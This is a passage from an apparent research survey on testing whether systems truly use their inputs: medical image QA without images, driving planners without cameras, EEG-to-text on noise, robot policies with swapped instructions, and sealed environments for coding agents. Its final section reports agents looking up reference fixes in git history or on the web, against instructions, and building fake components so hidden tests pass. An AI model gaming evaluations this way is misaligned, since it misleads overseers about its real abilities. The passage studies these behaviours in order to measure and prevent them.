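| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 49% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the three with images and kept the smallest share of it without them. Its two ratios below 50% conflict with the paper's statement that, in every pair, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. The counts may come from a separate run. Either way, the models keep much of their accuracy without images, but "70–80%" oversimplifies the results.

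Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On the private test set, it beat every leading image model they compared it with, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The base model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before. The trained model's advantage over the radiologists was that it had studied 100,000 questions from the same source. The result is very strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA does not require reading X-rays, though it does not show who reads them better.

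The wording of the prompt affects how well a model scores on a blind test. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23, worse in 5 and the same in 2. They suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image draws on patterns that it does not use when it has been told to guess. That is possible, but the new instruction also asked the model to write out its reason, so two things changed at once. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on the two benchmarks where they tried it. It is safer to try several prompts and treat the highest score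 as a lower limit on what the model can do blind.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that a model answering without the image sometimes relies on the text and sometimes seems to form something like an internal picture and answer from that. They reworded questions until one version got the same answer with and without the image, while another made the model say that it needed the image. They then trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to tell the two versions apart. Given the difference between the two versions' activations, the classifiers were right about 96–97% of the time on VQA-RAD, where the text contains few clues to the answer, and 71–76% of the time on MedXpertQA-MM, where it contains more. If both kinds of answer exist, rewriting questions would eliminate only those based on the text. The evidence is indirect, and Ben-Levi and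 colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test.

### From what a model could use to what it does use

None of these results shows that a model ignores the image when it has one, as Asadi and colleagues point out. Srikanth and Rudinger illustrate the general point with a thought experiment in which someone is taught a task from examples that contain giveaways. A learner who can't see the part needed for the task has to learn the giveaways, but one who sees everything may still learn to do the task properly.

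This bears on an early reading of the SNLI results. Gururangan and colleagues split the test into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. One of the best models of the time scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the giveaways. But the first group may simply be easier, even for a model that reads both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this more directly by editing the premises, and the model usually changed its answer when the premise changed. They had deliberately picked examples that a simpler model could already answer, where the model should be most likely to ignore the premise. They got similar results on a second task, in which a model judges whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. On that task, too, some examples had giveaways strong enough that the model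 confidently kept its old answer. They call partial-input results "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input and that someone should check whether it is.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues did both steps on the same material in *MedQA-MM* (September 2026). They collected 7,706 multiple-choice questions about medical images from six sources, including the image challenges of two medical journals. They gave 13 configurations of open models different parts of the input, always including the answer options.

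| | Question text withheld | Question text given |
|---|---|---|
| **Image withheld** | 29.71% | 53.96% |
| **Image given** | 43.84% | 62.63% |

Random guessing would give about 22%. The image adds 14.13 points when the question text is missing but only 8.67 when the text is present, so some of the information in the image is also in the text. The earlier reading example showed the same redundancy in a stronger form. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, is not included in these averages but shows the same pattern at a higher level. It scored 73.3% with the full input and about 61.6% without the image.

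Part of the text-only score can come from legitimate clinical information in the questions. A medical case usually includes the patient's age, symptoms and history, and a good doctor can often name the most likely diagnosis from those. Using them is part of the competence needed to handle clinical cases, but it is a side channel when the claim is that the model can read the scans.

The options-only score is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues also trained a text-only model to answer from the options and details such as their lengths and which source they came from. It got 38.12% overall and 57.78% on one of the six sources, MedThinkVQA, where guessing would give 20%. A second text-only model, which also had the question text, got 87.78% on questions from the study platform AMBOSS but only 54.72% on MedThinkVQA, less than the model without the questions. This is probably because the two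 models differed in size and training data, but even a trained model may miss patterns that are there.

Wang and colleagues edited the answer options to find out whether models use such patterns when they also have the image and the question. Test writers tend to make the right answer longer and more precise than the others, and in MedThinkVQA it was the longest option in 38.5% of the questions. The researchers took 306 questions with this flaw and had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two wrong options until at least one was longer than the right one. They changed nothing else. They ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version, and average accuracy was 6.58 points lower on the edited questions.

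Two other kinds of edit had smaller effects. Wrong options often contain words such as "always" or "only", which make them easy to reject, and toning these down in 101 questions lowered scores by 3.50 points. In another 101 questions, only the right option mentioned a detail such as a location or direction, and removing that contrast lowered scores by 4.77 points.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On the length edits, the small model Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7 points and GPT-5.4 lost 1.8, a drop small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4 also wrote the edits, which may have helped it, but its two smaller versions lost 2.8 and 6.3 points, which suggests that size matters.

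When accuracy dropped, the models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched ones 2.87 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder or clumsier, one would expect the new mistakes to spread over all the wrong options.

The extra words may still have made the wrong options more convincing for reasons other than length. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the edit in reverse, shortening the right option and leaving the wrong ones alone, and gave the models only the options. The models chose the right option 6.79 points less often. In the 71 questions where the right option was no longer the longest, they chose the longest wrong option 4.82 points more often, although its wording had not changed. In 21 questions where the edit had left the text identical, the change was −0.27 points, indistinguishable from zero. Shortening the right option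 may also have removed useful detail, so this test isn't conclusive by itself. But the two edits together strongly suggest that many of these models give some weight to length.

Medical reviewers checked a sample of 150 edits to the options and found 142 medically valid. Wang and colleagues also used their tests to build a harder set of 1,000 questions. The text-only score on this set is 5.21%, far below chance, probably because they had filtered out questions that models could answer without the image.

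Arrows, circles and boxes drawn around the finding in the images also gave away answers. Wang and colleagues erased these marks from 200 images and compared the models' answers. Most models' scores fell little, with GPT-5.4 losing 0.05 points and GPT-5.4-mini losing 3.55. How often a model mentioned the marks poorly predicted how much its score depended on them. The MedGemma models, which Google built for medicine, mentioned them in 41% of their explanations and scored slightly better on average without them, while the GPT models mentioned them in 19% and lost 1.18 points.

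## Replacing or contradicting one input of a trained system

As with questions about images, removing an input from a trained system can give a very different result from training a new system without it. Researchers have done both with self-driving cars.

### Cameras and speed in a driving test

nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, has been a common test for systems that plan a car's path from camera images. The system predicts where the car will go over the next three seconds, and its error is the average distance from where the human driver went. Most systems also receive the car's own speed and motion data, which researchers call the *ego status*.

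In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), researchers at Baidu trained a small network without camera images, and its average error was about 20% lower than that of camera-based systems. But the network received the car's past path, which came from the human driver and might have revealed what the driver did next. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues removed the past path and kept only the speed, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command. The error was 0.35 m, as good as that of the leading camera-based planners, VAD (0.37 m) and UniAD (0.46 m). Li, Yu and colleagues also removed inputs from VAD.

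| Input removed | From the trained VAD | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 0.46 m (images blanked) | 0.35 m (the small network) |
| Speed and motion data | 6.16 m (speed set to zero) | 1.25 m (VAD retrained) |

By this measure, the trained VAD hardly needed its cameras, and a network that never had any could match it. VAD did much worse without the speed and motion data, but retraining recovered a large part of the loss. The 6.16 m also reflects the choice of replacement value. Setting the speed to zero falsely indicated that the car was standing still, so VAD predicted that it would barely move. The figure therefore shows how closely VAD follows the speed input, but gives little information about how well it could plan without one.

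The cameras mattered so little partly because 73.9% of the data is driving straight ahead. Simply continuing at the current speed gives an error of 0.83 m. The error measure also misses some of what the cameras contribute. When Li and colleagues counted how often a predicted path crossed the edge of the road, blanking the images raised VAD's rate from 2.47% to 3.71%. This measure can also mislead, because a stationary car doesn't leave the road. VAD had its best rate, 1.23%, with its speed set to zero.

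Later benchmarks include more difficult driving. On the more varied scenes of *DriveE2E* (2025), the Baidu network had the largest error of the systems tested and drove worst when it controlled the car in simulation. Another benchmark, NAVSIM, leaves out scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed, and scores systems on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. A small network given only the ego status scores 66.4, while the camera-based planner DrivoR scores 93.7.

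Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, found that the benchmark mostly doesn't require a planner to see the traffic, though it appears to. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored representations of images from earlier drives through the same place, and briefly retrained the planner on them. These representations contain the layout of the road and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not the cars that are there now.

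| Input besides the ego status | NAVSIM score | Routes completed on Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Detailed road map | 86.6 | not tested |
| Nothing | 72.9 | 2.4% |

NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan. The car's recorded motion at the start often shows that the human driver had already begun to brake, and the memory supplies the crosswalk ahead. The planner also drove more cautiously from memory, which avoids many collisions within four seconds. These advantages help less in Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill and must complete whole routes in a simulator.

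Löwens and colleagues also ran the same planners on NAVSIM scenes in another simulator, RealEngine. When the planners only proposed a path, they scored about the same with memory as with cameras (87.1 against 86.6). They scored lower with memory when they drove (72.3 against 88.2), and the gap widened when the simulator added other road users to create hazards (28.1 against 53.8). This comparison is more informative than blanking the images, because it separates what the cameras show about the road from what they show about the traffic.

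### What to put in place of the input

A trained network usually needs a value for every input, so removing one means replacing it. The replacement should carry no information about the answer but otherwise resemble the training data, and no common choice fully meets both requirements.

A *blank* is a constant input, such as a black image or the average of all images. *DERAIL* (2026) reports a test of robot policies, the networks that choose a robot's movements, in which an average image replaced the camera view. Success fell almost to zero, although the objects were nearly always in the same places and a robot could have repeated a memorised movement. The robots moved erratically or kept drifting in one direction. They may have needed to see the objects, or the unfamiliar image may have disrupted them. Results are easier to interpret when a blank does little harm. VAD's planning error rose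 by only 9 cm with blank images, even though it had presumably never seen any in training, so it cannot have relied much on the real images for that score.

*Noise* has more variation than a blank input, but it can also make a system perform worse. *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes text classifiers that also received recordings of a reader's brain activity. When random noise replaced the recordings, the classifiers mostly did worse than classifiers given only text. Doing better with the recordings than with noise is therefore weak evidence that the recordings help, and the classifiers should also do better with the recordings than with text alone.

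*Shuffling* keeps the real data but breaks its link to the answers. For its comparison, *Brain-to-text* (2015), a study of decoding speech from electrodes on the surface of the brain, shifted the training recordings by half their length and left the labels in place. The signals kept their typical properties and the labels kept their frequencies, but the two no longer matched. *Feasibility of decoding covert speech in ECoG with a Transformer* (2024) rearranged pieces of the signal in time for its comparison model. This also breaks the link, but it can destroy the signal's natural rhythm if the pieces are short.

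*Swapping* replaces an input with the same kind of input from another example. Each input looks normal on its own, but the combination may not, as when a question about a broken wrist comes with a chest X-ray. A swapped input also contains evidence for its own answer, so testers can use it in a different kind of test, described below. Matched edits, like the lengthened exam options in the previous section, disturb the input less but take more work. Testers face the same choice of replacement when they disable a part inside a network.

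Training a new system on the replacement makes it familiar, at the price of testing a different system. The safest design does both.

### Brain recordings or noise

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have reported systems that turn EEG into text, which could help people who cannot speak. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested one such design with random numbers in place of the brain signals.

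The data came from volunteers who read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. An eye tracker showed which word a volunteer was looking at, and for each word the system received 840 numbers describing the EEG at that moment. A small network converted these into input for BART, a language model, which then generated the sentence.

BART writes one word at a time, and each choice depends on the words before it. In training, developers usually feed such a model the correct previous words instead of its own guesses, a technique called *teacher forcing*. Some earlier EEG studies also used it during testing. That opens a large side channel, since a language model can often guess the next word of a sentence from its correct beginning.

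Jo and colleagues trained the system on either EEG or noise and tested each version on both. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

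The system trained on EEG scored no lower when it was given noise, so the EEG was not helping it. The system trained and tested only on noise scored just as well, so no part of the score required EEG. Supplying the correct previous words nearly tripled the score.

The column without teacher forcing is essential because the previous words could be a redundant channel that hides some ability to read EEG. Any such ability should have appeared when Jo and colleagues closed that channel too, but none did.

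One volunteer's sentence described a film as neither particularly good nor monstrous. Without teacher forcing, the EEG system produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946," and the noise system produced text about someone's degree from the University of Virginia. With teacher forcing, both systems produced the same garbled film review, word for word.

T5, another of the language models tested, is a possible exception. Without teacher forcing, it scored 16.64 when trained and tested on EEG and 15.54 when trained and tested on noise. With a different selection of recordings, the scores were 16.76 and 16.26. Gaps of this size could come from a faint trace of language in the EEG or from ordinary variation between training runs.

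None of the four conditions is a positive control. A positive control, such as recordings with a planted signal, would show whether the system can learn from its EEG input when there is something clear to learn. Without one, the failure could come from the EEG, the amount of data or the design of the network. The journal article *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025) reports the same pattern, with many models doing at least as well on noise as on EEG.

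Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, agree that such systems generally fail to produce meaningful text without teacher forcing, but they blame the existing benchmark datasets, which in their view ignore the instability of EEG signals. They made a new dataset using a 128-electrode cap and report evidence that decoding without teacher forcing is feasible. They use repeated recordings from the same person and score the output by comparing vectors. They add that noise in EEG still limits what any system could decode.

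If the same sentences appear in training and testing, a system could succeed by recognising which known sentence the person is reading, which is much easier than decoding new text. Even then, training a copy on noise in place of the recordings would show whether the recordings contribute anything.

*Learning Interpretable Representations Leads to Semantically Faithful EEG-to-Text Generation* (2025) uses the same reading data as Jo and colleagues, but aims for the gist of a sentence instead of the exact words. It reports generating sentences grounded in the EEG without teacher forcing. One of its tests is to match recordings with the right texts. A system that ignores the recordings can only match them by chance, however fluently it writes.

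### When removing an input improves behavior

In a hypothetical example, two networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the windshield and dashboard, while the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when it drives, the light stays off until the network itself brakes, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. The second network has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians, and it drives well.

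This example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Causal confusion occurs when a system trained to imitate someone learns to treat something that merely accompanies an action as its cause. The light is a side channel that works in the recordings but stops working when the system takes control.

Checking the system on more recordings therefore gives the wrong answer. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a video game with realistic traffic, in which one network also received the car's recent path as input. It predicted the recorded driving better than a network without that input, but when the two networks drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in Pong by printing the player's previous action as a number in the corner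 of the screen. The network given the number predicted the demonstrations better and played worse.

Their remedy also closes channels. They trained one network with random sets of its inputs blanked out and a signal marking which ones were blank. Including blanks in training avoids the problem with replacing inputs only afterward. They then had the network play with different sets of inputs and recorded its total reward each time. They fitted a linear model to these results rather than trying every possible set. The model gives each input one weight, according to whether including it tends to raise or lower the reward.

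On two simple control tasks, the method needed only a few dozen rounds to drop the previous action as an input and keep the inputs that mattered. Because it gives each input a single weight, it could miss inputs that are useful only in combination. It also has to let a partly trained system act, which is hard to do safely with a car. De Haan and colleagues tested it only in games and simulations.

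The most common form of the problem may be the copycat, a network that repeats its previous action. People's actions change slowly, so a network whose input reveals its previous action gets a good training score by repeating it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a way to discourage this copying using only the recordings. Similarly, a driving network that receives its own speed as input can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each version of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or expensive corrections from an expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works on another.

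For robot arms, the misleading input can be the position of the robot's own body. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that training without this input raised the average success rate from 0% to 85% when the height changed, and from 6% to 64% when objects moved sideways. With the input, the robots tended to repeat the movements from training. Two wide-angle cameras on the wrist gave the robots a full view of the task, so they didn't need the position input.

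Whether removing an input helps also depends on how the system was trained. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that one planner trained on recordings scores nearly 10 points lower when it receives additional data on the car's own motion. The paper's own planner does better with such data. It learned by driving in a simulator, where its actions affected what happened next, and was rewarded for staying close to the human's path. A planner that stays stopped because it is already stopped loses reward in the simulator, whereas on recordings the same shortcut looks like good prediction.

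### Robots that may not need their instructions

A *vision-language-action policy* is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Many such policies succeed on more than 90% of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only slightly, in where the objects start.

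When the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" was replaced with strings such as "xxx", the robot still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket. When the original instruction was kept but a can of alphabet soup was put in the dressing's place, the robot picked up the soup. When the dressing was removed and nothing replaced it, the robot grasped at the empty space.

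Such robots may not ignore instructions everywhere. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares parts of LIBERO in which the instruction matters to different degrees. All ten tasks in the Goal suite use the same scene, so only the instruction shows whether to turn on the stove or move the bowl. In the Object suite, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a policy can infer the task from the scene.

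The experiments tested two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. In some runs, the policy received gibberish or an empty instruction instead of the correct one. In others, it received the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene.

| Policy and instruction | Measure | Goal suite | Object suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, gibberish or empty | Does the intended task | 10–13% | 97–100% |
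| OpenVLA-OFT, swapped | Does the newly instructed task | 97% | 0–1% |
| π0.5, gibberish or empty | Does the intended task | 7–12% | 62–72% |
| π0.5, swapped | Does the newly instructed task | 97% | 28% |

In the Goal suite, both policies need the instruction and follow it. Without a readable instruction, each performs a default task, which is occasionally the intended one.

The Object suite results show why contradicting a cue can reveal more than removing it. OpenVLA-OFT scored almost perfectly on gibberish, either because it ignores instructions in these scenes or because it uses the scene only when it can't read the instruction. The swapped instructions were clear and named another object in view, but the policy almost always did the scene's usual task anyway, which shows that it largely ignores instructions there. A single copy of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all the suites behaved the same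 way, following 98% of swapped instructions in the Goal suite and none in the Object suite.

π0.5 was less consistent. In the Object suite it did the newly instructed task 28% of the time, the scene's usual task 30% of the time, and neither task 42% of the time. Xie and Alanwar could tell these apart because they checked whether the robot had completed any of the possible tasks. A test that recorded only success or failure on the instructed task would have counted the 30% and the 42% together as ignoring the instruction.

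Contradicting an input can also correct a misleading result from removing it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on the Object suite with unrelated random sentences, and separately with instructions that named another object in the scene.

| Policy | Success, normal instruction | Success, random sentence | Goes for the original object when told to take another |
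|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 64.9% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 52.8% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 87.0% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 49.2% | 96.3% |

LingBot-VA seems to depend little on which object its instruction names. When the instruction named a different object, it went for that object only 1.8% of the time. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence halved its success rate, but probably because the sentence was so unlike a normal instruction. Replacing only the nouns with random ones, which keeps the sentence closer to normal, left the success rate at 83.4%.

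On real robots, Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. The requested object could still be read from the networks' internal activity, so the information had reached the networks but did not determine the action. In simulation, their π0.5 completed the new task 11.5% of the time, compared with 28% for Xie and Alanwar's. The two groups may have trained it differently or chosen different substitute objects.

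How much a policy relies on the instruction can also change during a task. *DERAIL* switched to a new instruction after the robot had started moving. In the Goal suite, π0.5 completed the new task 90.0% of the time after a switch at step 10, but only 34.4% after a switch at step 25. The researchers had cleared any queued movements, so these did not cause the drop. By step 25 the gripper is often close to an object, and in the training examples a gripper close to an object nearly always goes on to grasp it, so the scene itself indicates which task the robot had been doing.

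The instruction still has some influence at that point. The researchers ran the policy with the new instruction and with a competing one, then pushed the robot's movement further in the direction of the difference. If the instruction had no effect, there would have been no difference to amplify. In another simulated benchmark, this raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6% when the instruction changed mid-task.

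Xie and Alanwar also tried to create a shortcut. They fine-tuned a policy on the Goal suite with a colored square in the corner of every training image, using a different color for each task. The color alone identified the task, so the policy could have used it instead of the instruction. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy followed the instruction 92% of the time, almost the same as a policy trained without squares (93%). When the instruction was unreadable, the policy did the task indicated by the square only 7–8% of the time.

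The policy probably never learned the square because it could already read instructions, which were enough to fit the training data. Even a cue that predicts the answer perfectly in training may not become a shortcut, so a tester who plants one as a positive control has to check that the system has learned it before relying on the result.

When the answer is a number, a conflict can also show how much weight each cue gets. In another of Xie and Alanwar's experiments, vision-language models estimated the position of a marker on a ruler from a picture and a sentence that disagreed slightly. Suppose the picture puts the marker at 0.50, the sentence puts it at 0.60, and the model answers 0.57. The answer is 30% of the way from the sentence's value to the picture's, so the picture's weight is 0.3.

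The best weights depend on how reliable each cue is. If the typical errors are σ₁ for the picture and σ₂ for the sentence, and they are independent and normally distributed, the picture should get a weight of (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). Xie and Alanwar blurred the picture or made the sentence vaguer to see whether the models adjusted. All six models adjusted in the right direction, but most adjusted too little. Depending on the model, 39% to 78% of the answers repeated the midpoint of the range given in the sentence. An average weight of 0.3 on the picture may therefore come from a model that copies the sentence on most trials and reads the picture on the rest, without combining the two.

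## Sealing the environment in which an agent is tested

The robots and language models described so far received only the inputs their testers gave them. An AI agent can get more during the test by running programs, opening files and searching the web. The tester therefore has to control what the agent can reach while it works, as well as withhold part of the prompt.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench and its successors, which test coding agents. Each task starts from a bug that programmers once fixed in a public software project. The agent gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. A good score is supposed to show that the agent can work out a repair from what it was given, but the original fix is public, so the agent may be able to find and copy it.

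CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent looks up the answer during a test. This differs from training contamination, in which the model saw the test material while it was learning, because the agent can find an answer that appeared after its training ended.

### Where the answers are

| Channel | What an agent can find there |
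|---|---|
| Stored history of the project | Later versions of the code, including the fix |
| Public web | The fix on a code-hosting site, or a contestant's account of how to solve a puzzle |
| Installed software | A newer copy of the program it is supposed to repair |
| Hidden tests and leftover files | The expected outputs, or the answer itself |
| Feedback and error messages | Details of the hidden tests or the reference solution |
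| Data from after a forecast was due | The outcome |

Test designers easily create such leaks by accident. CAISI once left a solution in a configuration file that agents could open. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the 147 environments being used to train a model. Sixty of them gave the model some form of the reference answer, most often through feedback, tool results or error messages.

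Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-software company Cursor, describes a more indirect leak. An agent tried to reproduce a bug using the copy of the program installed on its machine. The bug didn't appear because that copy already included the fix. The agent concluded that somebody had solved the problem and started searching for the solution.

Estimates of how often agents copy answers vary widely. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that CAISI found looked-up solutions in at least 0.3% of its logs from a set of hacking challenges and 0.1% of those from SWE-bench Verified, all with models from 2025 or earlier. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents retrieved the reference code in 16% of 5,174 runs, although the prompt forbade it. One model did so in 40% of its runs. The tasks were different,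 so these figures don't measure a trend.

### Running the comparison

The tester first lists every place where the agent could find the answer, including the grader's replies. The tester then builds a sealed copy of the environment that closes those channels but keeps the same working files, tools, instructions and time limit. The same agent attempts every task in both versions, preferably several times, because agents' results vary from run to run.

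Comparing results task by task is more informative than comparing averages. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone would produce about equal numbers of each.

The tester then reads the transcripts to see where the answers came from. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* separates three questions: whether the environment exposed the answer, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a hidden file but its contents don't affect the submitted work, the score is still valid.

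Large evaluations produce too many transcripts for people to read, so testers usually have language models read them first. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving the reviewing models a list of known shortcuts with examples, plus a category for anything else. People then checked the cases where cheating seemed to have succeeded.

### SWE-Bench Pro with and without its later history

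Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, compared two versions of the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The released version set the code back to its state before the fix, but the project's stored history still contained later changes. The sanitized version had the same working files but no later history. Agents had no internet access in either.

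| Model | Released | Sanitized | Drop (points) | Solved after viewing the exact fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | 1.1 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 55.9% | 0.6 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.4% | 45.8% | 0.6 | 1.1% |
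| Grok 4.2 | 51.6% | 51.0% | 0.6 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 53.9% | 53.5% | 0.4 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 44.3% | 44.1% | 0.2 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.2% | 50.1% | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.4% | 50.0% | −0.6 | 0% |

The released scores have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so most of these drops could be due to chance, but Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 clearly did worse without the later history. Opus 4.6 lost more than the last column accounts for, probably because a model can also learn the fix from neighbouring changes, which that column leaves out. GPT-5.4 lost less than the column accounts for, probably because it could have solved some of those tasks without looking at the fix.

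Gupta and colleagues also tested four Qwen models and added a condition in which they prompted the model to study the history before editing anything.

| Model | Released | Released, told to study the history | Sanitized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 64.51% | 43.39% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.44% | 55.51% | 47.68% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40% | 66.81% | 49.68% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70% | 48.91% | 45.22% |

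Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.36 points under its normal prompt, about twice the 6.9-point maximum stated in the paper's introduction. Its sanitized score is close to the 44.3% its developer publishes.

The extra instruction works as a positive control. Removing the later history did not lower Qwen3.5 27B's score, but telling the model to consult the history raised it by 8 points. A small gap between open and sealed scores therefore shows only that the agent made little use of the leak under that prompt. Some of the gain may have come from older history, which an engineer could properly consult. Giving the same instruction in the sanitized version would have separated that part of the gain from the part due to the leak, but Gupta and colleagues don't report that condition.

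### Closing the web as well

Claude Opus 4.8 first ran on SWE-Bench Pro with the stored history and the web open. An auditing agent read 731 of these runs without knowing which had passed, and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. The model had found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and in the stored history in 9%. Jain then closed the history and most of the web.

In the sealed version, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, whose tasks cover nine programming languages, they lost 9.1 and 7.5 points respectively. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on either benchmark. The size of the loss also seems to depend on how long a model works. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 8 to 9 points at its two highest settings for reasoning effort, but about 4 to 5 at the lower ones.

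If 63% of the successful runs used a retrieved fix, those runs make up about 55 points of the 87.1% score. Sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points, so Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the fix. Dan and colleagues report something similar for a frontier model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. Agents often look up answers they could have worked out, so judging them by transcripts alone would understate their ability.

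The results for Opus 4.6 are harder to reconcile. It lost almost 7 points in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, which removed only the later history, but less than 1 in Jain's, even though Jain's also restricted the web. The two teams used different prompts and different software to run the agent. Jain notes that attempts to find the answer became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. The gap between open and sealed scores may therefore be quite different for the same model in another setup.

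### Agents try other routes

When one channel is closed, agents often use another. After Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from one group of coding tasks, agents fetched the project or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest.

A list of blocked websites is a weak seal because the answer may be on an unlisted site. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the history and blocking several GitHub addresses, and warns that these fixes may not be comprehensive. Jain blocked everything except software package registries, which agents sometimes need to install missing components. But these registries may also hold newer versions of the program under repair.

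Dan and colleagues used a stricter seal when they rebuilt SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. During a run, the agent could reach only the service that ran its language model. When the network was open, Claude Opus 5 had contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the project it was repairing in 25.

When the stricter seal kept agents from downloading a component, some built a fake one outside the code they were supposed to submit. These solutions passed the hidden tests in the agent's own workspace. Dan and colleagues caught them by copying only the submitted changes into a fresh environment and running the tests there, where the solutions failed. This step doesn't catch a fake component inside the submitted changes, so they also audit the submissions.

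In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026), nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks from large open-source projects, with no network access and all later history removed. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the history and then elsewhere on the machine. At least one model searched on 18 of the 20 tasks, and more models tended to search on harder tasks.

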